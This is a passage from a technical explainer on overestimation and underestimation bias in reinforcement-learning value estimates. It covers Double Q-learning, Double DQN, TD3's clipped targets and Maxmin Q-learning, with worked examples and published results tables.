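The standard response to these findings has been to train two critics and use the lower estimate in the target, but some overestimation can remain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured it on a real robot arm trained with HIL-SERL, which uses the lower of two critics' estimates, in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. In HIL-SERL, a human operator watches the robot learn and takes over when it goes wrong.

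The robot had five tasks, and it received a reward only for completing them. In episodes where the operator stepped in and the task succeeded, the researchers used a separate model to find the stretches in which the robot had been making poor progress before the intervention. On those stretches, they subtracted the discounted return from the critic's estimate:

| Task | Average critic error with HIL-SERL |
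|---|---|
| Pressing down a toaster handle | +0.029 |
| Inserting a block into a slot | +0.114 |
| Picking up a toy banana | +0.019 |
| Moving an eggplant to a plate | +0.054 |
| Moving a part from one peg to another | +0.060 |

The set-up implies returns between 0 and 1, so these errors are modest, but all five are positive.

It is less clear what these errors should be measured against. The return may be too high a baseline for what the robot could earn alone, because it includes the operator's rescue and the sample contains only successes. The critic may therefore overestimate the robot's own ability by more than the table suggests. But the researchers chose stretches where the robot had gone astray, and detours lower the discounted return. At their discount factor of 0.98, 20 extra steps reduce it by a third. Even an accurate critic might not have predicted a particular detour, so part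 of the gap could come from the choice of stretches. Liu and colleagues use the return only as a diagnostic reference, because the true values are unknown.

They also explain this overestimation differently from DQN's. When an episode succeeds, bootstrapping carries the value of success back through every earlier step, including the bad moves that made a rescue necessary. The critic then overvalues those moves, even though the episode succeeded because the operator stepped in. The measurement therefore shows that a current actor-critic agent can overestimate values on real hardware, but not that maximization bias is the cause.

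Their method lowers the targets on the bad stretches and also trains the actor directly on the operator's corrections. It raised the average success rate from 58.0% to 82.5%, even though it made the critic too pessimistic on all five tasks, with average errors ranging from −0.042 to −0.152. On four of the five, the new error was larger in size than the old one. On the insertion task, removing the changes to the critic's targets cut the success rate after 30 minutes of training from 90% to 60%. The new estimates, though mostly less accurate, seem to have been more useful because they were low on the bad stretches.

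### Critics in language-model training

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train language models, and some methods use a critic. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the critic estimates the expected reward for each partial response, and the algorithm uses those estimates to work out which tokens led to more reward than expected.

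This arrangement makes the bias described above less likely, partly because the critic's target contains no maximum over possible tokens. According to *TPPO* (2026), the critic learns the success rate of continuations that the model actually generates, and this target changes as the model does. The critic may therefore lag behind the model, but if the model is improving, the lag would tend to make the critic's estimates too low.

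Unlike the actor in DDPG, the actor in language-model training also does not follow the critic's gradient. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) found that existing actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to reduce the variance of updates, and that learning a policy directly through the critic remains unexplored in this setting.

Finally, the critic often does not bootstrap. A parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much its targets rely on its own later estimates. With γ = 1 and a reward R only at the end, the target for position t in a response of T tokens is

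λ^(T−t) · R + (1 − λ) · [ V(next state) + λ V(the state after that) + … ]

where V is the critic's estimate. When λ = 1, the terms with V vanish and the target is just the final reward. When λ = 0.95, the reward has a weight of only about 0.6% in the target 100 tokens before the end, and nearly all of the rest comes from the critic's own estimates.

Where such critics do bootstrap, researchers report different problems from those of DQN. The survey describes two sources of bias identified in the paper on VC-PPO, a variant of PPO. The first is that trainers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which was built for a different purpose. The second is that with λ below 1, the final reward barely reaches the early tokens. VC-PPO therefore trains the critic before the main training begins and sets λ = 1 for the critic's targets. *DVPO* (2025) describes a critic with a one-step bootstrapped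 target, where the main concern is that noisy rewards make the targets vary too much and destabilise training.

Critics that never bootstrap still make errors. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with λ = 1, so the critic learned without bootstrapping. To check the critic, they stopped responses partway, had the model finish each one several times, and took the average reward as the value of the partial response. These values often changed sharply when the model made a mistake or found the right approach, but the critic's estimates hardly changed.

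They trace part of this flatness to the loss function. Every position in a response has the same target R, and the average squared error separates into two parts:

average of (V − R)² = (average V − R)² + variance of V within the response

Training therefore directly penalises a critic for changing its estimate partway through a response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, the true success rates would still minimise the loss over all responses, but in practice the critics did not reach those rates.

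A flat critic overestimates some states and underestimates others. Suppose a response has an 80% chance of success until a mistake halfway through, and a 10% chance afterward. A critic that estimates 45% throughout is 35 points too low before the mistake and 35 points too high after it, so its average error is zero. DQN's estimates, by contrast, are consistently too high. But Li and colleagues mainly compared changes within a response, which would stay the same if every estimate were raised by the same amount, so their results do not rule out a general upward shift.

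In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that larger critics were not reliably better. They kept the language model fixed and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success rate, again without bootstrapping. The errors were about the same at every size and varied sharply between runs. The paper reports squared errors, which don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

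Good evidence shows that language-model critics are inaccurate, but these studies do not show the systematic overestimation found in DQN and DDPG. This fits the Hopper experiment, in which bootstrapping made the estimates diverge only once an actor was learning to exploit them. However, these studies are weaker evidence than a direct measurement of the average gap would be.

Many developers now avoid this problem by training without a critic. Shan and colleagues note that PPO-style methods have fallen out of favour because an accurate critic is hard and expensive to train. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead generate several responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's own reward. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first one gets 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.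 GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the same response (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. Neither method stores a value estimate that could become inflated. Their disadvantage is that they give every token in a response the same credit, including tokens in correct steps that came before a mistake.

VinePPO recovers some of that detail by generating extra continuations from points within a response and averaging their rewards. Each average is an unbiased estimate of the value at that point, but this method takes much more computation. Using the highest of several such averages as a value would reintroduce maximization bias.

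## Double estimators, which choose with one estimate and value with another

The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average because an error that makes an option look best also inflates its recorded value. A double estimator avoids this by using two independent sets of estimates. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate in one set and takes that option's value from the other. A lucky error in the first set can still determine which option the agent picks, but it no longer inflates the value.

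### The two-action example with a second set of estimates

In the earlier example, two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the highest estimate averages 0.5. Suppose the agent instead has two sets of estimates with independent errors, and uses one to choose an action and the other to value it. Whichever action it chooses, the second set's estimate for that action is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the double estimator averages 0, the true value.

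The result is different when one action is better than the other. Let action 1 be worth 0.2 and action 2 still be worth 0, with the same noise. The choosing set then has four equally likely outcomes:

| Choosing set, action 1 | Choosing set, action 2 | Highest estimate | Action picked | Average of the valuing set's estimate for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | −1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
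| −0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

An agent that used only the choosing set, as Q-learning does, would average (1.2 + 1.2 + 1 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.65. The double estimator averages (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.15. The best action is worth 0.2, so the single estimator is 0.45 too high and the double estimator is 0.05 too low. The double estimator's shortfall comes entirely from the case where the agent picks action 2, because the valuing set gives an unbiased estimate of the wrong action.

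### Lemma 1

Van Hasselt's Lemma 1, from his 2010 paper, covers any number of options and any kind of noise. If both sets of estimates are right on average and their errors are independent of each other, then

average of the double estimator ≤ value of the best option

The two sides are equal if the agent always picks a best option. If there is any chance that it picks a worse one, the double estimator is too low on average.

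To prove this, take all the runs in which the agent picks a particular option. The valuing set's errors are independent of that choice, so its estimates of the option's value average out to the true value across those runs. The average over all runs is therefore a weighted average of the options' true values, with weights given by how often the agent picks each option. It can't exceed the highest true value, and it is lower if the agent ever picks an inferior option.

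When all the options are equally good, every choice is correct, so the double estimator has no bias. If the errors are independent, this is also where the single estimator does worst.

### Exchanging one bias for another

A double estimator can have a larger error than a single estimator. Suppose action 1 in the example is worth Δ, where Δ is between 0 and 2. The agent picks action 2 a quarter of the time, so the double estimator is too low by Δ/4, while the single estimator is too high by 0.5 − Δ/4. At Δ = 1, both are off by 0.25. At Δ = 1.6, the single estimator is 0.1 too high and the double estimator is 0.4 too low.

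The example also favors the double estimator, because both of its sets are as accurate as the single estimator's one set. An agent with a limited number of samples has to divide them between the two sets, which makes each set noisier and wrong choices more common.

Statisticians call this technique cross-validation. They choose a model with one part of the data and test it on another. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, shows that, for some problems, every form of cross-validation has a larger bias than the plain maximum. The agent can also swap the roles of the two sets and average the two results, which makes the estimate less variable. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) points out that this does not necessarily halve the variance, because the two results are correlated. Averaging also does not reduce the bias,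 since both results are too low on average for the same reason.

Van Hasselt reports that Blumenthal and Cohen proved in 1968 that no estimator of the highest mean is unbiased for every pair of normal distributions, and that later work extended the result to more options and other distributions. The reason is roughly that the true maximum has a corner. If action 2 is worth 0 and the value of action 1 rises from −1 to 1, the maximum stays at 0 until the actions are equal and then rises. With normal noise, the average of any estimator changes smoothly as the true values change, so it can't match the maximum exactly at the corner.

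The direction of the bias can matter more than its size. Suppose a researcher tests many versions of an algorithm and wants to know whether the best one beats a rival. Relying on the highest test score makes the researcher more likely to conclude wrongly that it does, while an estimate that is too low on average makes that mistake less likely.

### Double Q-learning

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in the same 2010 paper, uses a double estimator in the Q-learning target. The agent keeps two tables of value estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and repeats these steps:

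1. Choose an action *a* in state *s* using both tables. Van Hasselt's agents averaged the two estimates for each action and usually took the action with the highest average.
2. Observe the reward *r* and the next state *s′*.
3. Pick one of the tables at random to update.
4. If it is Q₁, find *a**, the action with the highest estimate in Q₁ for *s′*, and look up its value in Q₂:

   Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a) ]

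5. If it is Q₂, do the same with the tables swapped.

In the two-state task from the first section, going forward from A gives a reward of 1 and leads to B. Suppose that in B, Q₁ has an estimate of 9 for *right*, after two lucky wins, and 7.5 for *left*. Q₂ was trained on different episodes, a win and then a loss, and its estimate for *right* is 3. To update Q₁ for going forward from A, the agent picks *right* because it has the highest estimate in Q₁, but uses the value from Q₂. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, whereas Q-learning with Q₁ alone would use 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. Going forward and then right is worth 6.4 on average, so 3.7 is too low. With better luck in Q₂ the target could have been too high, but the luck that made *right* look best in Q₁ does not raise it.

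Lemma 1 applies only approximately here. Each step of experience updates just one table, but each table's targets are computed using estimates from the other, so errors in one can spread to the other.

In the roulette experiment, where Q-learning still valued bets at over $22 after 100,000 trials, Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster and did not significantly underestimate them. The lack of significant underestimation fits the lemma, because walking away is only about 5 cents better than placing one more bet, so choosing a bet by mistake barely lowers the estimate.

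The results were more mixed in a three-by-three grid with the same random rewards as Wagenbach and Sabatelli's. Double Q-learning earned much more reward per step than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer than Q-learning's to the value under the best policy, about 0.36. The agent's behaviour improved because its estimates ranked the actions better, although they were still inaccurate.

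The ranking of actions may also be imperfect. *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto's textbook, has an example in which noisy rewards make the wrong choice, going left, look attractive. An agent that explores at random 10% of the time would go left 5% of the time even with a perfect ranking. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reports a test in which Double Q-learning still went left slightly more than 5% of the time after its behaviour had levelled off.

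### What happens in the limit

Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the optimal values with probability one. The conditions are much the same as for Q-learning, except that both tables must receive infinitely many updates.

The proof rewrites the Double Q-learning target for Q₁ as the ordinary Q-learning target plus one extra term:

r + γ Q₂(s′, a*) = r + γ Q₁(s′, a*) + γ [ Q₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s′, a*) ]

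The extra term depends on how much the two tables disagree. Van Hasselt shows that, on average, the updates shrink this disagreement towards zero, provided the choice of table doesn't depend on the reward or the next state. Once the tables agree, the extra term vanishes and only Q-learning remains, which converges. As with Q-learning, the theorem does not bound the error after a given number of updates.

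*The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2020) compares the errors of Q-learning and Double Q-learning late in training. If Double Q-learning uses twice the step size and outputs the average of its two estimates, its mean-squared error is asymptotically the same as Q-learning's. The error of either estimate alone is at least as large as Q-learning's. With equal step sizes, Double Q-learning learns more slowly at first because each estimate learns from only half the samples.

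The analysis assumes that there is a single optimal policy and that both methods converge to it. It therefore describes a stage at which the agent already picks the right actions and maximization bias has disappeared. The second estimate could still help, but only before then.

### Double DQN

Training a second neural network is costlier than keeping a second table. DQN, however, already contains two sets of estimates, in its main network and its target network. Van Hasselt and colleagues used both in Double DQN. Writing Q for the main network and Q⁻ for the target network, the two agents' targets are:

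- DQN: r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′)
- Double DQN: r + γ Q⁻(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a*)

The researchers acknowledged that this does not fully separate choosing from valuing, because the target network is an older copy of the main one. Immediately after each copy, the two networks are identical, so Double DQN's target is the same as Q-learning's.

To see the effect of this dependence in the two-action example, suppose the valuing set is an exact copy of the choosing set with probability p and is otherwise independent of it. When both actions are worth 0, the double estimator averages 0.5p, so half of the original bias remains at p = 0.5.

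Even so, the change produced large gains in 2016. The table gives scores on 49 Atari games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score:

| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, starting with up to 30 idle moves | 93.5% | 114.7% | not reported |
| Median, starting from positions in human play | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Mean, starting from positions in human play | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

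The Double DQN column is the best evidence for the new target, because that agent kept the settings tuned for DQN. The retuned agent copied its target network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000, which kept the two networks different for longer. It also explored less and had a slightly different output layer, so separating choice from value does not account for all of its improvement.

In the test with idle moves, the score on *Road Runner* rose from 233% to 617%, but scores fell on some other games, including *Centipede* (from 63% to 21%) and *Atlantis* (from 452% to 321%).

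### Deep Double Q-learning

Double DQN trains only one network directly. Nagarajan and colleagues asked what would happen if a deep agent followed the 2010 algorithm more closely, with two value functions that learn from each other. Their agent is called Deep Double Q-learning, or DDQL. When it updates Q₁, its target is

r + γ Q₂⁻(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁⁻(s′, a*)

The minus signs again mark target copies. The update for Q₂ reverses the roles. The agent draws a separate batch of stored experience for each function and plays according to the average of the two functions.

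DDQL needed several adjustments to work. Its two functions share a single network except for the output layer, and both start with the same weights. The agent updates them every eight steps, whereas Double DQN updates its network every four. The researchers found that more frequent updates lowered DDQL's scores.

They trained both agents on 57 Atari games. Double DQN still overestimated its returns in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it earned no reward. DDQL usually overestimated too, but by less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games. DDQL's aggregate score, averaged over the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of extreme results, was 31% higher. Its average performance over all of training was better in 47 games. Its losses were mostly small, but on *H.E.R.O.* its final score was 18,282, compared with 27,156 for Double DQN.

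Two further tests suggest that fewer updates, which give errors less opportunity to compound, do not explain these results. DDQL still overestimated less than Double DQN when DDQL updated every four steps, and updating Double DQN every eight steps did not improve its score.

The researchers also varied how much of the network the two functions shared:

| What Q₁ and Q₂ share | Overestimation | Aggregate score compared with Double DQN |
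|---|---|---|
| Everything except the output layer | Highest of the three | +31% |
| Only the layers that process the image | Intermediate, often below zero | +32% |
| Nothing, with two separate networks | Lowest, often below zero | +23% |

The middle column shows what we would expect from Lemma 1. As the two functions become more independent, errors in one stop reinforcing errors in the other, and overestimation turns into underestimation. Going from shared image layers to fully separate networks reduced overestimation further but lowered the aggregate score.

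Results varied widely by game. Fully separate networks scored 99,211 on *Demon Attack*, compared with 9,060 for Double DQN, but 0 on *Venture*, compared with 629 for Double DQN.

In a further test on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues gave each function its own replay buffer, so no step of experience could train both. Overestimation fell substantially again. The score dropped slightly when the functions shared most of a network and substantially when they had separate networks. They suggest that functions trained on different data have to generalise better, and that shared layers make this easier.

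These experiments are good evidence that correlation between the two estimates causes much of the remaining overestimation, but weaker evidence that overestimation lowered the scores. Sharing layers, separating data and averaging two functions all affect learning in other ways, and the least biased agent did not play best.

### Estimates that settle in the wrong place

Lemma 1 concerns a single estimate of the best value. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when an agent repeatedly bootstraps from such estimates. In the paper's model, every update adds a new random error, and these errors don't get smaller over time, as might happen when a neural network is trained imperfectly. The paper calls a set of state values an approximate fixed point if one more noisy update leaves it unchanged on average.

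Their example has two states and γ = 0.99. In the *plain* state, every action pays 1 and stays there, so the state is worth 100. In the *choice* state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or move to the plain state for a reward of 1. Staying forever is worth 1.1 / 0.01 = 110, and moving is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The errors are uniform between −1 and 1, far too small to hide a difference of 10. Yet the double estimator has three approximate fixed points:

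| Estimated value of the choice state | Chance that the agent stays |
|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% |
| 101.159 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

The agent can get stuck at an estimate of 100.162. The target for staying is then 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 ≈ 100.26, only 0.26 more than the target for moving. With errors of up to 1 in each estimate, the agent picks the wrong action 37.8% of the time, so the new estimate averages 100 + 0.622 × 0.26 ≈ 100.16, almost the same as before. The target for staying would be much higher if the estimate were based on always staying, but it also reflects how often the agent moves by mistake.

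On average, updates push estimates just below the middle value, 101.159, down towards 100.162, and estimates just above it up towards 110.

A run of lucky errors can free the agent from the lowest value, so Ren and colleagues compare the poor fixed points to saddle points in optimisation, where progress can stall temporarily. In 1,000 simulated runs with normally distributed errors and a small step size, nearly a third still had not found the optimal solution after 200,000 updates.

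The agent isn't overestimating while it is stuck. Ren and colleagues prove that, with independent errors, every such fixed point is the true value of some policy, the one that results when the errors interfere with the agent's choices. An agent that stays 62.2% of the time does earn 100.162 from the choice state. Comparing its estimates with its own returns would show no gap, although it could earn almost 10 more. Eliminating the measured bias therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned well.

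Ordinary Q-learning is not preferable, because in this example it settles on a poor policy and overestimates that policy's value. In the plain state, where both actions are equally good, taking the maximum of two estimates with these errors adds an average of 1/3 to every target. This accumulates to 33.3, so Q-learning would value the plain state at 133.3 instead of 100. Solving the same equations for the choice state gives only one fixed point, at about 133.5, where the agent stays only 60% of the time. Whether Q-learning can have several fixed points in other tasks was an open question when Ren and colleagues wrote. They show that taking the lower of two estimates can produce several fixed points in a slightly modified version of their example.

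Their remedy is to set a lower bound on the target. The agent builds a simplified table of the game from its stored experience, calculates values from it, and uses either the table's value or the usual target, whichever is higher. In the two-state task, a lower bound of 100.5 was enough to get the agent unstuck. The method also improved on Double DQN in Atari games, though this does not prove that the Atari agents had been stuck in the same way. Taking the higher value risks overestimation again if the table's values are too high, so the researchers calculate them conservatively.

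Other researchers adjust the bias directly. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) proposes a version of Double Q-learning for tasks with many actions, in which raising a setting K moves the bias from negative to positive. K = 1 gives ordinary Double Q-learning, and the paper argues informally that some higher K removes the bias.

That setting is hard to find because it depends on the gap between the actions' true values, which is one of the things the agent is trying to learn. In the two-action example, an agent can balance the two biases by making the valuing set a copy of the choosing set some of the time. If the true values are 0.2 and 0, the average estimate is exactly right when the agent does this 10% of the time, because 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.2. If the true values are 1 and 0, the agent has to do it 50% of the time.

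## Clipped and minimum-based estimators

A double estimator removes overestimation only to the extent that its two sets of estimates have independent errors. In actor-critic agents, the two sets were too similar. In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues therefore proposed the cruder correction of using the lower of two critics' estimates in the target. Agents for continuous control still commonly do this, and much of the later work concerns how far to lower the target.

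### Why two critics were not enough

In an actor-critic version of Double DQN, the current actor chooses the next action and the target network values it:

target = r + γ Q⁻(s′, π(s′))

This separates choosing an action from valuing it only if the target network Q⁻ has different errors from Q, the critic the actor follows. But the actor changes slowly, so Q and its lagging copy Q⁻ tend to overrate the same actions. When Fujimoto and colleagues tried this target on the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d, the critic overestimated returns about as much as DDPG's did.

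They also adapted the original Double Q-learning, using two actors and two critics. Each actor learns from its own critic, and the other critic values its actions:

target for Q₁ = r + γ Q₂⁻(s′, π₁(s′))

This agent overestimated less, but still noticeably. Its critics learn from the same replay buffer, and each one's targets contain the other's estimates, so they share errors. In some states, Q₂ is higher than Q₁ for the first actor's action. Q₁ already tends to overestimate that action's value, so using Q₂ instead makes the overestimate worse in those states.

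### The lower of two estimates

The clipped double estimator uses whichever critic's estimate is lower:

target = r + γ min( Q₁⁻(s′, a′), Q₂⁻(s′, a′) ), where a′ is the actor's choice in s′

This target is never higher than one computed from the first critic alone. To save computation, Fujimoto and colleagues train a single actor on Q₁ and give both critics the same target. The critics also learn from the same batches, so they differ only because of their random starting weights.

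In the two-action example, both actions are worth 0 and every estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. One set of estimates chooses the action, and its estimate for the chosen action is +1 in three cases out of four. The other set's estimate for that action is +1 half the time. The lower of the two is +1 only when both are, which has a probability of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Otherwise it is −1, so the average is

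3/8 − 5/8 = −0.25

The plain maximum averages +0.5 here and the double estimator averages 0, so clipping overshoots when the two sets are independent.

Real critics are not independent. If the second set is an exact copy of the first with probability p, the double estimator averages 0.5p, as before, and the clipped estimator averages 0.5p − 0.25(1 − p), or 0.75p − 0.25. The clipped estimator is unbiased at p = 1/3, but at p = 0.8 it averages +0.35, only slightly better than the double estimator's +0.4. Taking the minimum can only correct errors on which the critics disagree, which may partly explain why critics can still overestimate values despite clipping, as on the robot arm described earlier.

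Clipping also lowers the estimate when there is no overestimation to correct. If one action is better than the others by more than 2, noise of ±1 can't change which action has the highest estimate, so the plain maximum and the double estimator are both right on average. The clipped estimator still takes the lower of two noisy estimates of that action's value. Three times out of four, at least one of them is too low by 1, and otherwise both are too high by 1, so the result is too low by 0.5 on average.

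### Is it safer to underestimate?

Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their target may underestimate values, but consider this far preferable to overestimating them. An actor moves towards actions that the critic overrates, which spreads the error to other estimates, but it avoids actions that the critic underrates, so those errors tend not to spread.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" also notes that clipped targets favour states with reliable value estimates, which should make policy updates safer. This happens because the lower of two noisy estimates falls further below the true value, on average, when the noise is larger. If two independent errors are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average shortfall is 0.5. For errors of ±3, it is 1.5.

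The first argument applies to an action that the critic underrates compared with its alternatives. But clipping also lowers the value of the action that the actor chooses, and this value is used in the target. A shortfall of 0.25 in every target accumulates to 5 at γ = 0.95, just as an excess would. The shortfall can also make the agent end an episode too early. Suppose the agent can stop now for a reward of 5, or take a route that is truly worth 6 and has ten bootstrapped steps left. If each target is too low by 0.2, the estimate for the route is about 6 − 1.6 = 4.4, so the agent stops.

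Underestimates can also be harder to correct, because the agent may rarely try an action it underrates. Ciosek and co-authors named this problem "pessimistic underexploration", according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*.

*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a numerical example that contains a mistake. A familiar action is worth 1 and an untried one is worth 2. The critic overrates them by 0.01 and 0.1, and the agent subtracts uncertainty penalties of 0.01 and 0.5. Gao and colleagues conclude that the familiar action then looks better, but the adjusted values are 1 and 1.6, so the agent still prefers the untried action. The penalty on that action would have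 to exceed 1.1 to reverse the order. Their general point is sound, but the harm depends on how large the penalty is relative to the difference in value between the actions.

### TD3's results, then and since

Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) adds the clipped target and two other changes to DDPG. It updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' errors can shrink between actor updates. It also adds a little random noise to the action in the target, so that a narrow spike in the critic's estimates has less influence.

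Fujimoto and colleagues trained TD3 for a million steps on seven simulated tasks, with ten runs each. On Ant, a four-legged robot, TD3's best average return was 4,372, compared with 1,005 for a standard version of DDPG and 889 for their retuned version. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, TD3 reached 9,637 and the standard DDPG reached 3,306. But the retuned DDPG reached 8,577 without any of TD3's three changes, so most of the gain on HalfCheetah came from better settings.

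They also removed or replaced parts of TD3 to see which ones mattered. The figures are average returns at the end of training:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 with a Double Q-learning target | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| TD3 with a Double DQN target | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
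| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with clipping | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

Clipping mattered most on Ant, where removing it lowered TD3's return by 80%. On Hopper, it helped only when combined with the other changes. On HalfCheetah, TD3 did slightly better without clipping, though the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, and adding clipping alone to the retuned DDPG lowered its return by 23%.

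These are the inventors' own results from 2018, but other groups have since run TD3 again. Chen and colleagues trained DDPG and TD3 on the same four robots, with five runs each, and also measured the average error in the estimates:

| Task | DDPG's error | TD3's error | DDPG's return | TD3's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +428 | −187 | 641 | 3,811 |
| HalfCheetah | +102 | −238 | 9,958 | 10,105 |
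| Hopper | +315 | −23 | 1,712 | 3,197 |
| Walker2d | +391 | −82 | 2,063 | 4,360 |

The comparison supports the central 2018 findings that DDPG overestimates and that TD3 gets much higher returns on three of the four tasks. It also shows that TD3 underestimates instead. On HalfCheetah, TD3's underestimation is more than twice as large as DDPG's overestimation, and the return hardly changes. The comparison can't isolate the effect of clipping, because TD3 differs from DDPG in other ways.

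Gao and colleagues also ran TD3 ten times per task on newer versions of the same robots. It scored 8,259 on HalfCheetah, 3,216 on Hopper, 4,008 on Walker2d and 5,397 on Ant, broadly similar to the original results.

TD3's lead over other methods has held up less well. In 2018, it scored 4,372 on Ant against 655 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that rewards the actor for keeping its behaviour somewhat random. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SAC scored 4,102 on Ant, slightly more than TD3, and the two were level on HalfCheetah. The version of SAC now in use also takes the lower of two critics' estimates.

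### Maxmin Q-learning

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, made the strength of the correction adjustable for agents that choose from a list of actions. Their agent keeps N sets of estimates and works as follows:

1. For each action, find the lowest of its N estimates.
2. Usually take the action for which this lowest estimate is highest, and store the experience in a replay buffer.
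3. Pick one of the N sets at random, and draw a random batch of stored experience to update it.
4. Use r + γ max min Qᵢ(s′, a′) as the target, where the minimum runs over the N sets and the maximum over the actions.

Maxmin Q-learning with one set of value estimates (N = 1) is ordinary Q-learning. With two sets (N = 2), it takes the lower estimate for every action before picking one, whereas clipping picks an action using one set and then takes the lower of the two estimates for that action.

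In the two-action example, the lower of an action's two estimates is +1 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. The higher of these two minima is −1 only if both are, which has a probability of 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The average is therefore

7/16 − 9/16 = −0.125

This is half the size of clipping's error. Given the same two sets of estimates, maxmin can never produce a lower value than clipping, because it takes the best of all the minima, including the one for the action that clipping would have picked. The errors of the four estimators, with independent sets, are:

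| Estimator | Both actions worth 0 | One action better by more than 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maximum | +0.5 | 0 |
| Double estimator | 0 | 0 |
| Clipped double estimator | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Maxmin with two sets | −0.125 | −0.5 |

Lan and colleagues derive a general formula for the case in which all m actions have the same true value and the errors are independent and spread uniformly between −e and e. Take any threshold in that range, and let y be the fraction of the range that lies above it. A single error exceeds the threshold with probability y, so the lowest of N errors does so with probability y^N. The minima for all m actions are below the threshold with probability (1 − y^N)^m. Averaging over thresholds gives

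average bias of the target = γe(1 − 2P)

where P is the integral of (1 − y^N)^m from y = 0 to y = 1, which works out to

P = 1/(1 + 1/N) × 2/(2 + 1/N) × … × m/(m + 1/N)

With N = 1, P is 1/(m + 1), and the result is Thrun and Schwartz's formula for Q-learning. With two estimators and two actions, P = 1/1.5 × 2/2.5 = 0.533, so the bias is γe(1 − 1.067), or about −0.07γe. The formula gives these biases, in units of γe:

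| Number of estimators | 2 actions | 8 actions | 18 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.78 | +0.89 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.40 | +0.59 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +0.13 | +0.33 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.06 | +0.13 |
| 5 | −0.52 | −0.19 | −0.02 |

The number of estimators needed to remove the bias grows with the number of actions. Two estimators nearly remove it when there are two actions, but leave about half of it when there are eight. Four are about right for eight actions, though far too many for two, and an Atari agent with 18 joystick actions would need five.

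These figures apply only when all the actions are equally good. If one action is clearly the best, taking the maximum adds no upward bias, and the bias is the average of the lowest of N errors, −γe(N − 1)/(N + 1). With eight actions and four estimators, this is −0.6γe, ten times the bias for tied actions. A task usually contains both states where the actions are nearly tied and states where one is clearly best, so no single N is right for every state.

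Lan and colleagues show that the variance of the lowest of N estimates falls as N grows, if e stays the same. But if the estimators split a fixed number of samples, each one becomes noisier. Two estimators then give a variance 33% higher than a single estimate based on all the data, and the variance falls below the single estimate's only when N is at least 8. With eight estimators, the bias formula gives zero bias only for about 160 equally good actions. In practice, the estimators draw their batches from a shared buffer, so they need not split the data strictly, but their errors are less independent than the formula assumes.

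Lan and colleagues proved that maxmin Q-learning converges to the optimal values in the tabular case. They tested it on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. When they added a little noise to the rewards, maxmin performed about as well as Q-learning and Double Q-learning. With much more noise, maxmin was the most stable, while Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps.

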